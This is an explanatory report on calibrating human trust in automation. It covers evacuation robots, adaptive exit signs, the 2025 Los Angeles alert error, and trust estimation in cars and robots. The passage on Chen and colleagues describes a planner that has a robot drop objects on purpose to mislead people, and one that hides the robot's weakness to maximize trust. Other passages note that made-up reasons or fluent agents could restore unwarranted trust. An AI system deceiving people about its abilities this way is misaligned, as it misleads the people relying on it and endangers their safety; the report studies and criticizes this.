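4. **Attract attention, but keep interactions minimal.** The robot should give directions quickly, without answering questions or explaining at length.
5. **If the emergency calls for evacuation, get the most people out in the least time.** In a school shooting, the robot should instead direct people to shelter where they are.

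The first and third principles can conflict, because people are more likely to follow a robot with a commanding manner, whether or not it is right. How serious the conflict is depends on what "do no harm" means.

In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, each with one evacuee, the familiar door is the open route 900 times and the robot is right 95% of the time. Following the robot instead of using the door cuts the number of people who meet a blocked route from 100 to 50. Of those 50, 45 would have been safe using the door, but the total still falls because the robot directs 95 others away from a blocked door.

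Wagner writes that a robot must not mistakenly direct people toward danger, and that robots should not increase the risk to evacuees. This robot fails the first standard because it directs people toward danger 50 times, but it meets the second because it halves their risk. The second standard is more workable, since no alarm or firefighter could meet the first every time. But to apply it, a developer has to know how often the robot is right. Developers can't get that figure from the 2016 and 2023 experiments with physical robots, because people were steering the robots.

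Having someone in charge may not save time, either. Of Gershon's respondents, 32% left in a crowd with someone who had taken charge, and they described these leaders as calm, authoritative and knowledgeable. But these respondents were more likely to have started late. This doesn't show that the leaders slowed anyone down, because gathering a group takes time. Wagner raises a related worry that people may wait for a robot to arrive before they leave.

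A robot also faces moral limits on how it gets people to comply. Wagner thinks it may demand that people leave, but that threatening them would probably be wrong, as would lying or exaggerating in general. Withholding information may be acceptable, as when a rescuer doesn't mention a relative's death until the evacuee is safe.

### Does giving a reason help?

A robot could also persuade people by explaining itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this online in 2020 in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using the simulated office from the 2019 experiment. The robot first drove a figure eight on the way to a meeting, and a crowd later ran the opposite way from the robot's directions. About 60 people saw each message.

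| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only three of the differences were statistically significant. Both the "emergency robot" and the "closest exit" messages did better than no message, and "closest exit" also did better than the plain invitation.

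"Because I am a robot" is an empty reason, since everyone could see that. The researchers included it because a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues found that people complied more readily with a request that only sounded as if it gave a reason. The rise from 12% to 25% is consistent with that effect but was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points. The group with no message also came from the researchers' 2019 experiment, so some of the difference could be due to who signed up each time.

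The empty reason (25%) and the "closest exit" message (44%) did not differ significantly in their test either. The experiment therefore shows that some messages persuade people, but it is weaker evidence that people respond to the information in a message.

The most effective message gave people a false impression, because neither exit was closer than the other. Participants could see neither exit, so they had no way to check, and the message came from a robot that had just led them in a circle. Nayyar and colleagues caution that empty or incorrect explanations may still influence people.

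In a second experiment, with 116 people, they compared the "closest exit" message with one of about 60 words that also described the emergency and the robot's camera. The long message persuaded no more people (39% against 42%) and added 7.5 seconds, a large delay in a simulation where people typically got out in 30 to 37 seconds. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.05, which is borderline. Even so, there is little reason to use a longer message if it persuades no more people, and the result fits Wagner's advice to keep interactions short.

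The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with physical robots in 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic. Their physical experiments in 2023 did not settle whether reasons matter in a real corridor.

### Exit signs that cross themselves out

An ordinary exit sign points to the same door even if the fire is behind that door. In laboratory trials, only 38% of participants noticed a standard sign directly in front of them, though most of those who did followed it.

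Researchers at the University of Greenwich and their partners developed signs that change with the hazard. When an alarm sounds, lights run along the green arrow on signs that point to a usable exit, and a flashing red cross appears over signs that point to a dangerous one. In the laboratory, 77% of participants noticed the running lights, and everyone who noticed them followed the sign. The university's Fire Safety Engineering Group links the lights to the alarm because people learn to ignore signs they see every day.

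In the full system, fire detectors report smoke and heat while cameras count the people on each part of the platform. Software finds the closest match in a library of simulated fires, then simulates several evacuation plans faster than real time. It ranks the plans by expected deaths and injuries, evacuation time and other factors. A human controller chooses one, and the signs change to match.

The cross itself seems easy to understand. In *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*, Galea, Xie and colleagues showed several designs to 613 people in an online survey, and over 90% understood the concept. About half of the respondents worked in fire safety, but the researchers also analyzed the other respondents' answers separately.

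They then tested the signs at Sant Cugat station, near Barcelona, in 2013. Volunteers stood along a 38-meter platform with four exits and faced the track as if waiting for a train. When the alarm sounded, the signs directed everyone to the exit at one end. Galea, Xie and colleagues report these trials and three more from 2014 in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*. The table's last column leaves out people who were already closest to the intended exit.

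| Date | Signs | Spoken message | People | Went past a nearer exit to the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | A cross at three exits, an arrow at the fourth | "Leave by your nearest exit" | 152 | 43% |
| May 2014 | Each crossed-out exit also had an arrow to the open one | "Leave by your nearest exit" | 171 | 49% |
| June 2014 | As in May 2014 | "Leave immediately" | 139 | 58% |
| June 2014 | As in May 2014, with everyone starting at the far end | "Leave immediately" | 64 | 66% |

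In a comparison trial, ordinary signs pointed people to their nearest exit, and 99% used it. So the new signs changed the behavior of about half the people who had a nearer way out.

In the first version, someone standing under a red cross knew which exit to avoid, but might not have been able to see the green arrow at the far end of the platform. Adding an arrow to each crossed-out sign showed people where to go. Loudspeaker announcements had also been directing people to the crossed-out exits, and Galea and colleagues attribute the rise from 49% to 58% to removing that conflict. This is plausible, but chance could also explain a nine-point difference between two groups of 109. People on a platform also copy one another, so each group provides less evidence than 109 independent choices would.

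The final trial was the hardest, because all 64 people had to pass three crossed-out exits to reach the right one. Forty-two did so, and the other 22 left by the first exit they came to, where the imaginary fire was. In a real fire, smoke might have turned some of them back, but the trial had no smoke and everyone knew it was an exercise.

More information on a sign did not always help. In a questionnaire after the last two trials, 94% of those who had seen the plain green arrow agreed that it had helped them choose an exit, compared with 70% of those who had seen a sign with two crosses and an arrow. About a fifth of the answers described the combination of cross and arrow as confusing.

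### An evacuation warning for ten million people

A phone alert can reach a whole county, far beyond the people who could see a sign. On January 9, 2025, two days after deadly wildfires broke out across Los Angeles County, officials issued an evacuation warning for people near the new Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. But at 3:56 p.m. the warning went to phones throughout the county, which has about 10 million residents. LAist reported that people received it in Long Beach and on Catalina Island, off the coast.

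Software from the company Genasys was supposed to limit the alert to the danger area. It draws an outline, or polygon, on a map, and CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* explains that only phones inside the polygon should get the message. Insurance Journal reports that county officials had targeted this alert correctly. But the polygon never reached the federal system that passes alerts to phone networks, so the message went to everyone.

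*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the upload. Its software then failed to warn the county that the polygon was missing. The exact fault remains uncertain because, as Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress, nobody could reproduce it.

County staff canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but a corrected message took another 20 minutes. Canceling an alert stops further deliveries but does nothing for people who have already read it. The congressional report also criticized the original message for being vague about the location. If it had named the neighborhoods in danger, most people who received it by mistake could have seen at once that it wasn't for them.

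Over the following days, some phones received alerts that officials had already canceled. The county first said that phone towers had lost power and sent stored messages when they came back. The congressional report rejected this explanation and attributed the problem to overloaded networks, alerts without unique identifiers, and alerts that stayed active for too long.

Genasys has since changed its software to warn staff when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The county now puts the date and time in its messages. In October 2024, federal regulators required phone companies, by December 2026, to add links to maps showing the emergency and the user's position. Garcia's report also called for federal standards on how accurately and quickly alerts arrive. It criticized the federal emergency agency for not finishing a certification program for alert software that Congress had required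 five years earlier.

Genasys complained in its response that the investigation had ignored how much its software had sped up evacuation notices. The county's letter partly supports this, saying that staff previously drew each area by hand and moved files between several systems, which was slow and prone to error. Although the software removed many small mistakes, it also made a very large one possible.

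A 130-page review that the county commissioned from a consulting firm did not examine the error. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* quotes an official as saying that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. A September summary by Los Angeles County (2025) describes the county's evacuation-warning policies as outdated, unclear and contradictory, problems that better software would not fix.

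### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

After the alert, members of Congress warned that people might ignore or downplay future alerts, according to Government Technology. KNX News reports that local leaders broadly accepted that later alerts had become less credible. The fear is reasonable, but neither the congressional findings nor the county's letter measured whether people responded less to later alerts.

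Research is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

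The two findings may be compatible. If people don't know the local false-alarm rate, it can't discourage most of them from responding, but a few who have stopped heeding warnings could still account for many of the deaths. The studies also measured different things, and people may say they shelter when they don't. Neither study closely matches the situation in Los Angeles, where one mistaken alert reached millions of people at once, or in an office where the alarm goes off every month.

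LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied this question in an experiment. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a much larger penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and some also saw the probability of freezing.

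More false alarms made people follow the advice less and make worse decisions, a "cry wolf" effect. But slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Stating the probability improved both compliance and decisions.

Giving people a probability helps because it changes what they consider a false alarm. Suppose that leaving home needlessly causes a family 1 unit of harm, and staying when the fire arrives causes 20. They should leave whenever the chance of fire is above about 5%. If officials tell them the chance is 10%, they should go, but expect nine out of ten such trips to be unnecessary. If officials only tell them to leave, they will see those nine trips as mistakes.

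This works only if the stated probability is roughly right. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of nights, but fire officials have far fewer cases to learn from, and a wrong number stated confidently could do as much harm as an inaccurate confidence display in a car. Deciding whether to salt roads in an experiment is also calmer than escaping a fire. A percentage might help a family with an hour to decide whether to leave, but it is of little use to someone in a smoky corridor.

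### Empty roads in a wildfire

In December 2017, while the Skirball Fire burned beside a freeway, Los Angeles police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps. The Los Angeles Times reported that the apps were directing people onto open streets in burning neighborhoods.

The apps direct drivers to roads with little traffic because those roads are usually faster. In a wildfire, a road may be empty because everyone has fled or the police have closed it. Without information about the fire, an app that is better at finding empty roads could give more dangerous advice.

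A driver could easily overtrust such an app, because it had probably been right on hundreds of ordinary trips and the clear road ahead made it seem right again. We can't tell from the police request how many drivers took these routes. Switching the app off wasn't ideal, because a driver who didn't know the area then had to find another way round the closures.

In 2020 Google began showing the approximate boundaries of wildfires in its maps and warning drivers who were heading toward one. This supplies the missing information, but it can be out of date. Google updated the boundaries about once an hour, and a fire driven by strong wind can travel several kilometers in that time.

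### How to make compliance depend on being right

Louder alarms, brighter beacons and confident claims make people more likely to follow guidance, whether it is good or bad. To reduce both overreliance and underreliance, designers need features that make people follow good guidance more often than bad.

Live hazard data does this indirectly, by making the guidance right more often. The data's age matters as much as its accuracy. The announcement in the South Tower went out of date within a quarter of an hour, and the repeated alerts in Los Angeles were out of date when they arrived. A timestamp on each message lets people spot old guidance. It would be more accurate for a robot to say "The east stairs were clear one minute ago" than "The east stairs are clear".

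Giving a reason helps people tell good guidance from bad if they can check the reason. An evacuee who is told "Smoke on the east stairs" can look through the door, but one who is told "I know the closest exit" can't check the claim. Most people can also check an alert that names a neighborhood against their own location. Checking takes time, so the reason should be short and the evidence nearby. If the smoke is three floors away, the evacuee can't check it safely and has to trust the robot.

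People can also compare one source with another. Suppose a sign and a robot are each right 90% of the time about which of two routes is open, and their errors are independent. Both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. When they disagree, the evacuee knows that one of them is wrong. But if both get their information from the same smoke detector, they will always agree and still be right only 90% of the time. Designers should remove careless contradictions, such as the loudspeaker message at Sant Cugat, but they should not connect every device to a single source and then treat agreement as confirmation.

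Even good systems sometimes lose data, so designers have to decide what happens when they do. When the Los Angeles polygon went missing, the alert went to everyone by default. Sending it to no one would have been worse for people near the fire. The software now asks a member of staff, which is better than either option as long as someone answers quickly.

With its lights off, the Greenwich sign is an ordinary exit sign. That is a sensible fallback, although the sign may then point to the exit that the system had just crossed out. A robot with no current information should turn off its beacons, lower its arms and move out of the way, because people may follow it as long as it looks official. This would also ease the conflict between Wagner's first and third principles, since the robot would be commanding only when it had good reason to be.

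No one has yet tested these features against wrong guidance in a realistic evacuation. The signs at Sant Cugat always pointed to the intended exit, and both exits in the explanation experiment were safe. Researchers could repeat the station trial with theatrical smoke at one exit and point the green arrow there for half the participants. The signs would be getting the right response if most people followed the arrow when the exit was clear and turned back when they saw the smoke.

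## Can a machine estimate a person's trust and adjust to it?

The signs at Sant Cugat gave everyone on the platform the same message, including people who would follow any arrow and people who ignore signs. A machine that could tell such people apart could treat them differently. A car, for example, could warn a complacent driver early and leave a watchful one in peace. Researchers have built parts of such systems for driving simulators and laboratory robots. The full version is a loop:

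1. The machine observes what the person does, such as where he looks and whether he takes control.
2. It infers his trust, which it can't observe.
3. It predicts whether he will rely on it in the next situation.
4. It compares that prediction with how much reliance the situation warrants, and chooses an action, such as a warning, to narrow the gap.

The system then observes the driver's response and starts again. Commercial driver monitoring mostly reacts only to the first step, by warning a driver who has already looked away.

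### A trust update worked by hand

The loop needs a model of how trust changes with experience. In a very simple one, trust moves by a fixed fraction of the gap between what the machine just did and what the person expected:

*New trust = old trust + 0.2 × (performance − old trust)*

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and performance is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The 0.2 is the learning rate, chosen here for illustration. A driver who starts at 0.5 and sees eight successes, one failure and another success would change like this:

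| Event | Calculation | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st success | 0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) | 0.60 |
| 2nd success | 0.60 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.60) | 0.68 |
| 3rd success | 0.68 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.68) | 0.74 |
| 4th to 8th successes | Same rule, five times | 0.92 |
| Failure | 0.92 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.92) | 0.73 |
| Another success | 0.73 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.73) | 0.79 |

The failure lowers his trust by a fifth, but his trust was so high that he still trusts the car more than he did after two successes. If his trust was close to 1, a single failure can't lower it much below 0.80, however many successes came before. If the failure had come first, his trust would have dropped to 0.40.

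Whether a trust level of 0.73 is too high depends on why the car failed. If the car handles 90% of situations and this was one of the other 10%, the driver now trusts it too little. But suppose it failed because it had driven into glare, where it handles only half of situations, and the driver watches a film whenever his trust is above 0.6. On average, it would take about four more events in the glare before he stopped watching, and any of them could kill him. A car that had detected the glare and estimated his trust could predict that he would keep watching, and alert him immediately.

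A higher learning rate would make him adapt faster, but at 0.5, one failure would halve his trust, so he would also give up on an excellent car after one rare mistake.

Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, treat trust as a belief based on the successes and failures a person has seen. In the simplest version, which starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, trust after 98 real successes is 99/100. A failure then lowers it only to 99/101, or 0.98. Such a small drop is sensible if the car and the road never change, but dangerous if they do. Wen and Mounir therefore give older evidence less weight and look for thresholds at which the car should alert the driver. They applied the model to simulated interactions, which can't show that real drivers update their trust this way.

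There is some evidence for the simple rule, which predicts that a failure removes the same share of trust whenever it happens. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in a simulated car with conditional automation while they watched YouTube videos. On one drive the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% on average if the swerves came early in the drive and by 35% if they came late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once the car was driving well again, trust recovered fully, and the drivers went back to their videos.

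The rule leaves out the surroundings, though. On another drive, Ebinger and colleagues added heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing part of the payment. Average trust was 3.77 out of 7, compared with 5.72 on a sunny drive, and people took over more than twice as often. A model that counted only outright failures would not have predicted either difference.

### Estimating trust from gaze

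*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists ten earlier systems that estimate the state of mind of a person working with a machine. One of them, by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), estimated drivers' trust from where they looked and how much they used the automation. It used a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Suppose a driver's predicted trust is 0.73 and the measurement from the driver's gaze is 0.90. If the filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.25, its estimate is 0.73 + 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.73) = 0.77.

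Eighty people used a simulated car with conditional automation while searching for the letter Q among Os on a side screen. The car warned them about obstacles, and in three of the four groups it sometimes gave a false alarm, missed an obstacle or did both. The filter used the share of time each driver spent looking at the side screen, the share of time the automation was on, and the driver's score in the letter search.

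The researchers fitted the model to 76 drivers and tested it on the other four. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was below 10 points for one driver and below 20 for the other three. An error of 20 points would be almost as large as the 23-point gap in the worked example between the driver's trust (0.73) and the trust that the glare warranted (0.50).

One of the four drivers reported less trust after a false alarm, but then looked at the side screen more, used the automation more and scored better. The filter raised its estimate of the driver's trust. The driver's behavior may have been a truer sign of trust than the reported rating. But drivers could also earn a bonus for finding letters, so this driver may have looked at the screen more only to earn the money. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that glances are informative only when trust is relevant to them.

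### Predicting when a driver will switch the automation off

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to predict when a driver would use the automation. Their model tracks trust, perceived risk and mental workload. For trust, it calculates a new value every second:

*Next trust = a × present trust + b × roadworks + c*

"Roadworks" is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and *a*, *b* and *c* differ between drivers. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model, which describes each driver with twelve numbers, predicts that the automation will be on if the driver's trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

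The thresholds matter because people use rating scales differently. A trust score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing that this driver starts using the automation at 0.7. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a driver whose trust is far above their threshold should get more time to take over.

Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulated city route with construction zones and rated their trust, risk and workload at junctions. For most of them, trust or perceived risk explained when they used the automation. Trust changed slowly (*a* was close to 1). The model matched at least 80% of the record of use for 13 of the 16 drivers, but for three of those 13 it never predicted a change, which is enough to match a driver who leaves the automation on throughout.

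A better test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and predict the second half. The researchers did this for the seven drivers the model described best. The model was more than 80% accurate for four of them, and in one case it predicted all three takeovers. Its accuracy for the other three was 67%, 41% and 36%.

The 2026 version keeps a range of possible levels for trust, risk and workload, and each second it rules out those that don't fit what the driver is doing. Jeevanandam and Jain measured how reliably it gave a higher probability of automation use to moments when the automation was on than to moments when it was off, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. It averaged 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for 60 seconds ahead, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for a more conventional method. Scores varied widely between drivers.

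These averages leave out five of the 20 participants. Two crashed, and three didn't switch the automation on or off during the part of the drive used to train the model, so it had nothing to learn from. If any of those three left the automation on the whole time, they are the kind of driver a designer would most want to understand.

In both studies the automation never made a mistake, so using it was never overreliance. The models predict whether a person will use the car's automation, but nobody yet knows whether they can detect when a person is using it and shouldn't be. Neither model has yet controlled a car's behavior, which Jeevanandam and Jain name as a next step.

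### A robot that plans around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, did close the loop, for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. When the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scores points for each outcome:

| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
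|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the decision rule for reliance, a person should let the robot take the glass only if its chance of success is above 75%, the point at which the expected gain (0.75 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 9). For the can, the threshold is 67%. The sealed bottles carry no risk, so even a distrustful person can let the robot try them.

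The robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust. It kept a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and revised these during the task. It then chose the action with the best expected total score, including the action's effect on later trust. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to learn how trust changes and how people act on it. As in the simple update, failures lowered trust more when trust was high.

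They then compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, a wine glass. People often stopped that robot from moving the glass. The trust-aware robot moved the three bottles first and left the glass until last. Neither robot dropped anything. With the trust-aware robot, people intervened for the glass 31% less often among 201 online participants and 71% less often among 20 people who worked with a real arm. Its teams also scored significantly higher in both groups.

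Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware one did better because it attempted the glass after people had seen it succeed. A fixed rule of starting with the bottles would probably have produced much of the same benefit without estimating trust. A model of human choices that included trust fitted the data from the 222 people only slightly better than one without it, even though it had more parameters to adjust.

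### Lowering trust on purpose

Chen and colleagues also asked what the planner would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting the robot try to move the glass would lose the team 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. They gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot can reach for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that the person will probably intervene when it reaches for the glass. This plan scored an average of −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that kept trust as high as possible. Maximizing trust can therefore make a team perform worse, but no human participant has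 experienced the deliberate failures.

The deception also misleads people about which objects the robot handles badly. This robot handles bottles well and glasses badly, but somebody who has watched it drop three bottles will believe that it is bad with both. In Lee and See's terms, the person's trust now has poor functional specificity. Chen and colleagues considered failure as a signal because the arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could instead say "I usually drop glasses".

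It would be indefensible for a car at motorway speed or a robot in a burning building to fail deliberately to lower someone's trust. The same objection does not apply to lowering trust honestly, as Helldin's bars did for drivers in snow.

### When should a robot apologize?

After an error, a machine may need to restore trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015) with 319 people in a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour, and then an emergency began. Without any message, 71% of those led directly followed the robot in the emergency, compared with 24% of those led by a detour.

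Some of those who had seen the detour received an apology or a promise to be a better guide. The message made no significant difference when it came immediately after the mistake, but when it came during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit, they followed the guide about as often as people who had never seen a mistake. Telling people "This exit is closer" also worked, although another marked exit was about equally near.

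In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the comparison and found that 23% of people followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53% followed, so people seem to need time to take it in. Without an emergency, the rates after early and late messages did not differ significantly (42% and 50%).

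Both studies excluded people who couldn't say afterwards what the message had been, including 234 of 558 in the second study. This may exaggerate the benefit of a late message. An early message reached people before they had chosen whether to follow the robot, but someone who ignored the robot and ran for the exit sign would be likely to miss a late message and so be excluded.

Neither an apology nor a promise is evidence that the robot has improved. Suppose the exit people would otherwise use is clear 60% of the time. Using the following rates from Nayyar and Wagner's experiment, these are the numbers out of 100 who would take an open route:

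| Robot's condition after the error | Early message (23% follow) | Late message (70% follow) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed, robot right 90% of the time | 67 | 81 |
| Fault remains, robot right 30% of the time | 53 | 39 |

The well-timed apology saves 14 people from a blocked route if the robot is reliable again, but otherwise sends 14 more people into one. A designer should let a robot ask people to trust it again only after it has passed a check, and have it report the result, for example by saying "My map was out of date. I have a new one." If the robot can't run such a check, it should stay silent.

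A machine can also lose a person's trust without making an error. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. If the robot had a good reason to finish something else first, the explanation corrects undertrust, but a made-up reason might restore trust just as well.

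The drivers in Ebinger's study regained their trust without an apology or explanation, because the car drove well again. Their renewed trust was appropriate for the rest of the drive, but they did not know why the car had swerved or whether it would swerve again.

### One score for many abilities

George McGee trusted his Tesla to stop for a parked car but not for a stop sign. A single trust score can't represent that difference, so a car could not use an estimate of "moderate" trust to decide which mistake to warn him about. *Trust in automated vehicles* also warns against treating trust as one-dimensional, and Chen and colleagues list their single score as a limitation. A later planner, in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), models a person's and a robot's beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities. Calibrating these beliefs raised team performance and trust.

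Conversation could make the problem worse. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers cars with an agent that discusses the route, explains maneuvers and prepares the driver to take over, all in one voice. After months of good restaurant directions from that voice, a driver might rely on it more when it says the road ahead is fine. Feng presents this as a possibility to test, for instance by varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately. A single trust score may still be adequate if it predicts the choices that matter.

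Feng also points out that an agent changes the behavior it observes. Suppose it asks the driver to pause a film and look at roadworks, and he glances up and says "I'm ready". He may have understood the scene, or he may just be cooperating. A filter trained on spontaneous glances could misread a prompted one. A follow-up question would help, but it would use up time he may need for the takeover. After a driving error, a fluent agent could persuade the driver to accept the car again before its driving has improved.

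When a driver is already looking away, the car only has to detect whether he is ready to act, not what he thinks. An estimate of his trust would still help in choosing a remedy. A driver who looks away because he overtrusts the car needs to learn its limits, while a tired one needs to stop and rest, and the two can look much the same from gaze alone.

### Who decides what the trust is for?

A system that can move a person's trust toward the right level can also move it away from that level, depending on the target its designers choose. In Chen's simulations, a planner set to maximize trust had the robot that usually dropped glasses reach for the glass first. People were most likely to step in at the start, so they would be less likely to see the robot fail. This plan followed from the goal, without anyone programming the robot to hide its weakness. A company that rewarded its software for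 keeping drivers' trust high, or for hours of use, could unintentionally produce similar behavior.

A system that adjusts a driver's trust must also estimate how much trust the car deserves. In fog or glare, the car may assign high confidence to a wrong judgment. If the driver kept looking up at the road, the system might classify this as too little trust and reassure him, when his caution could have prevented a crash.

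Like a car's explanations, the system should therefore be tested both in a car that drives well and in one that drives badly. Until it passes, it would be safer to use the estimate to change the car's behavior and not to try to change the driver's beliefs. If the estimate shows too much trust, the car can slow down, leave a larger gap or request a takeover earlier, and if the estimate is wrong, the driver arrives a little late.

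## Does making a system appealing and easy to use cause overreliance?

A car that slows down whenever its software estimates that the driver trusts it too much may be hard to sell. People pay for driver assistance because it makes driving easier, and most safeguards against overreliance make it a little harder again. That suggests a general argument against making such systems pleasant to use:

1. People adopt machines that are easy and pleasant to use.
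2. Making a machine easy to use hides its effort and its limits.
3. People who can't see a machine's limits trust it beyond its ability.
4. Usability therefore works against safety.

The argument that appealing, easy-to-use systems cause overreliance is somewhat persuasive for cars that need supervision. But hiding effort is different from hiding limits, and designers can often do one without the other.

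### Hiding effort and hiding limits

Sales figures give some support to the claim about adoption. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars in China now have partial automation. But carmakers install these systems, so the figure doesn't show how many drivers choose to use them. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the carmaker BYD launched at least 21 affordable models with driver assistance at no extra charge.

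People also reject what they dislike, as US drivers did with the 1974 seat-belt device. That example supports designing for usability, because a safeguard can't protect people who have got rid of it.

The claim that ease of use hides a system's limits is weaker. Automation is meant to hide effort, and a driver loses little by not feeling each small steering correction. Limits often stay hidden because the design is hard to use. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a study in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and had to say whether its cruise control and lane centering were working. Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead.

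Most people struggled, though, when the vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's range, with or without a short introduction to the icons. Most of those without the introduction also had trouble identifying when lane centering was inactive. A clearer display would have been easier to use and shown more of the system's limits.

Making a system easier to use hides its limits when the effort removed also gave the user information. For example, a driver steering by hand has to notice faded lane markings, but once the car steers, he may not notice them until it drifts.

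### What drivers think "Autopilot" permits

People can also form a belief about a system's limits from its name, before they use it. In a companion survey, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems then on sale, without telling them which brands used the names or what the systems did. Each person was asked about two names, so roughly 800 people judged each one.

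For "Autopilot", 48% of people thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). More people thought it would be safe to text or read a book with "Autopilot", and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Chance can't explain a gap of 15 percentage points between groups this large. However, many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's system, so news stories and the company's reputation may have contributed to the gap along with the word itself.

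Names also led people to underestimate what a system could do. Autoblog (2019) reported that only 27% thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that allowed it. Nearly half wrongly thought it was safe with Autopilot.

The survey measured people's beliefs about a word, and owners may behave differently in the car. A modest name doesn't guarantee attention either, since the Volvo drivers whose attention slipped over a month were using a system called Pilot Assist.

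### California's case against Tesla

Tesla's marketing made stronger claims than the system's name. From May 2021, its website described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023.

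After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla. According to Electrek, the judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" follows "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading through ambiguity, and that the name "Full Self-Driving" is "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted these findings in December but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

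Tesla discontinued its Autopilot product in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so it avoided a DMV suspension.

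But Tesla also sued the DMV that month to reverse the decision and regain the right to use the old names. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the features don't make the car autonomous. No ruling on the suit had appeared by early December 2026.

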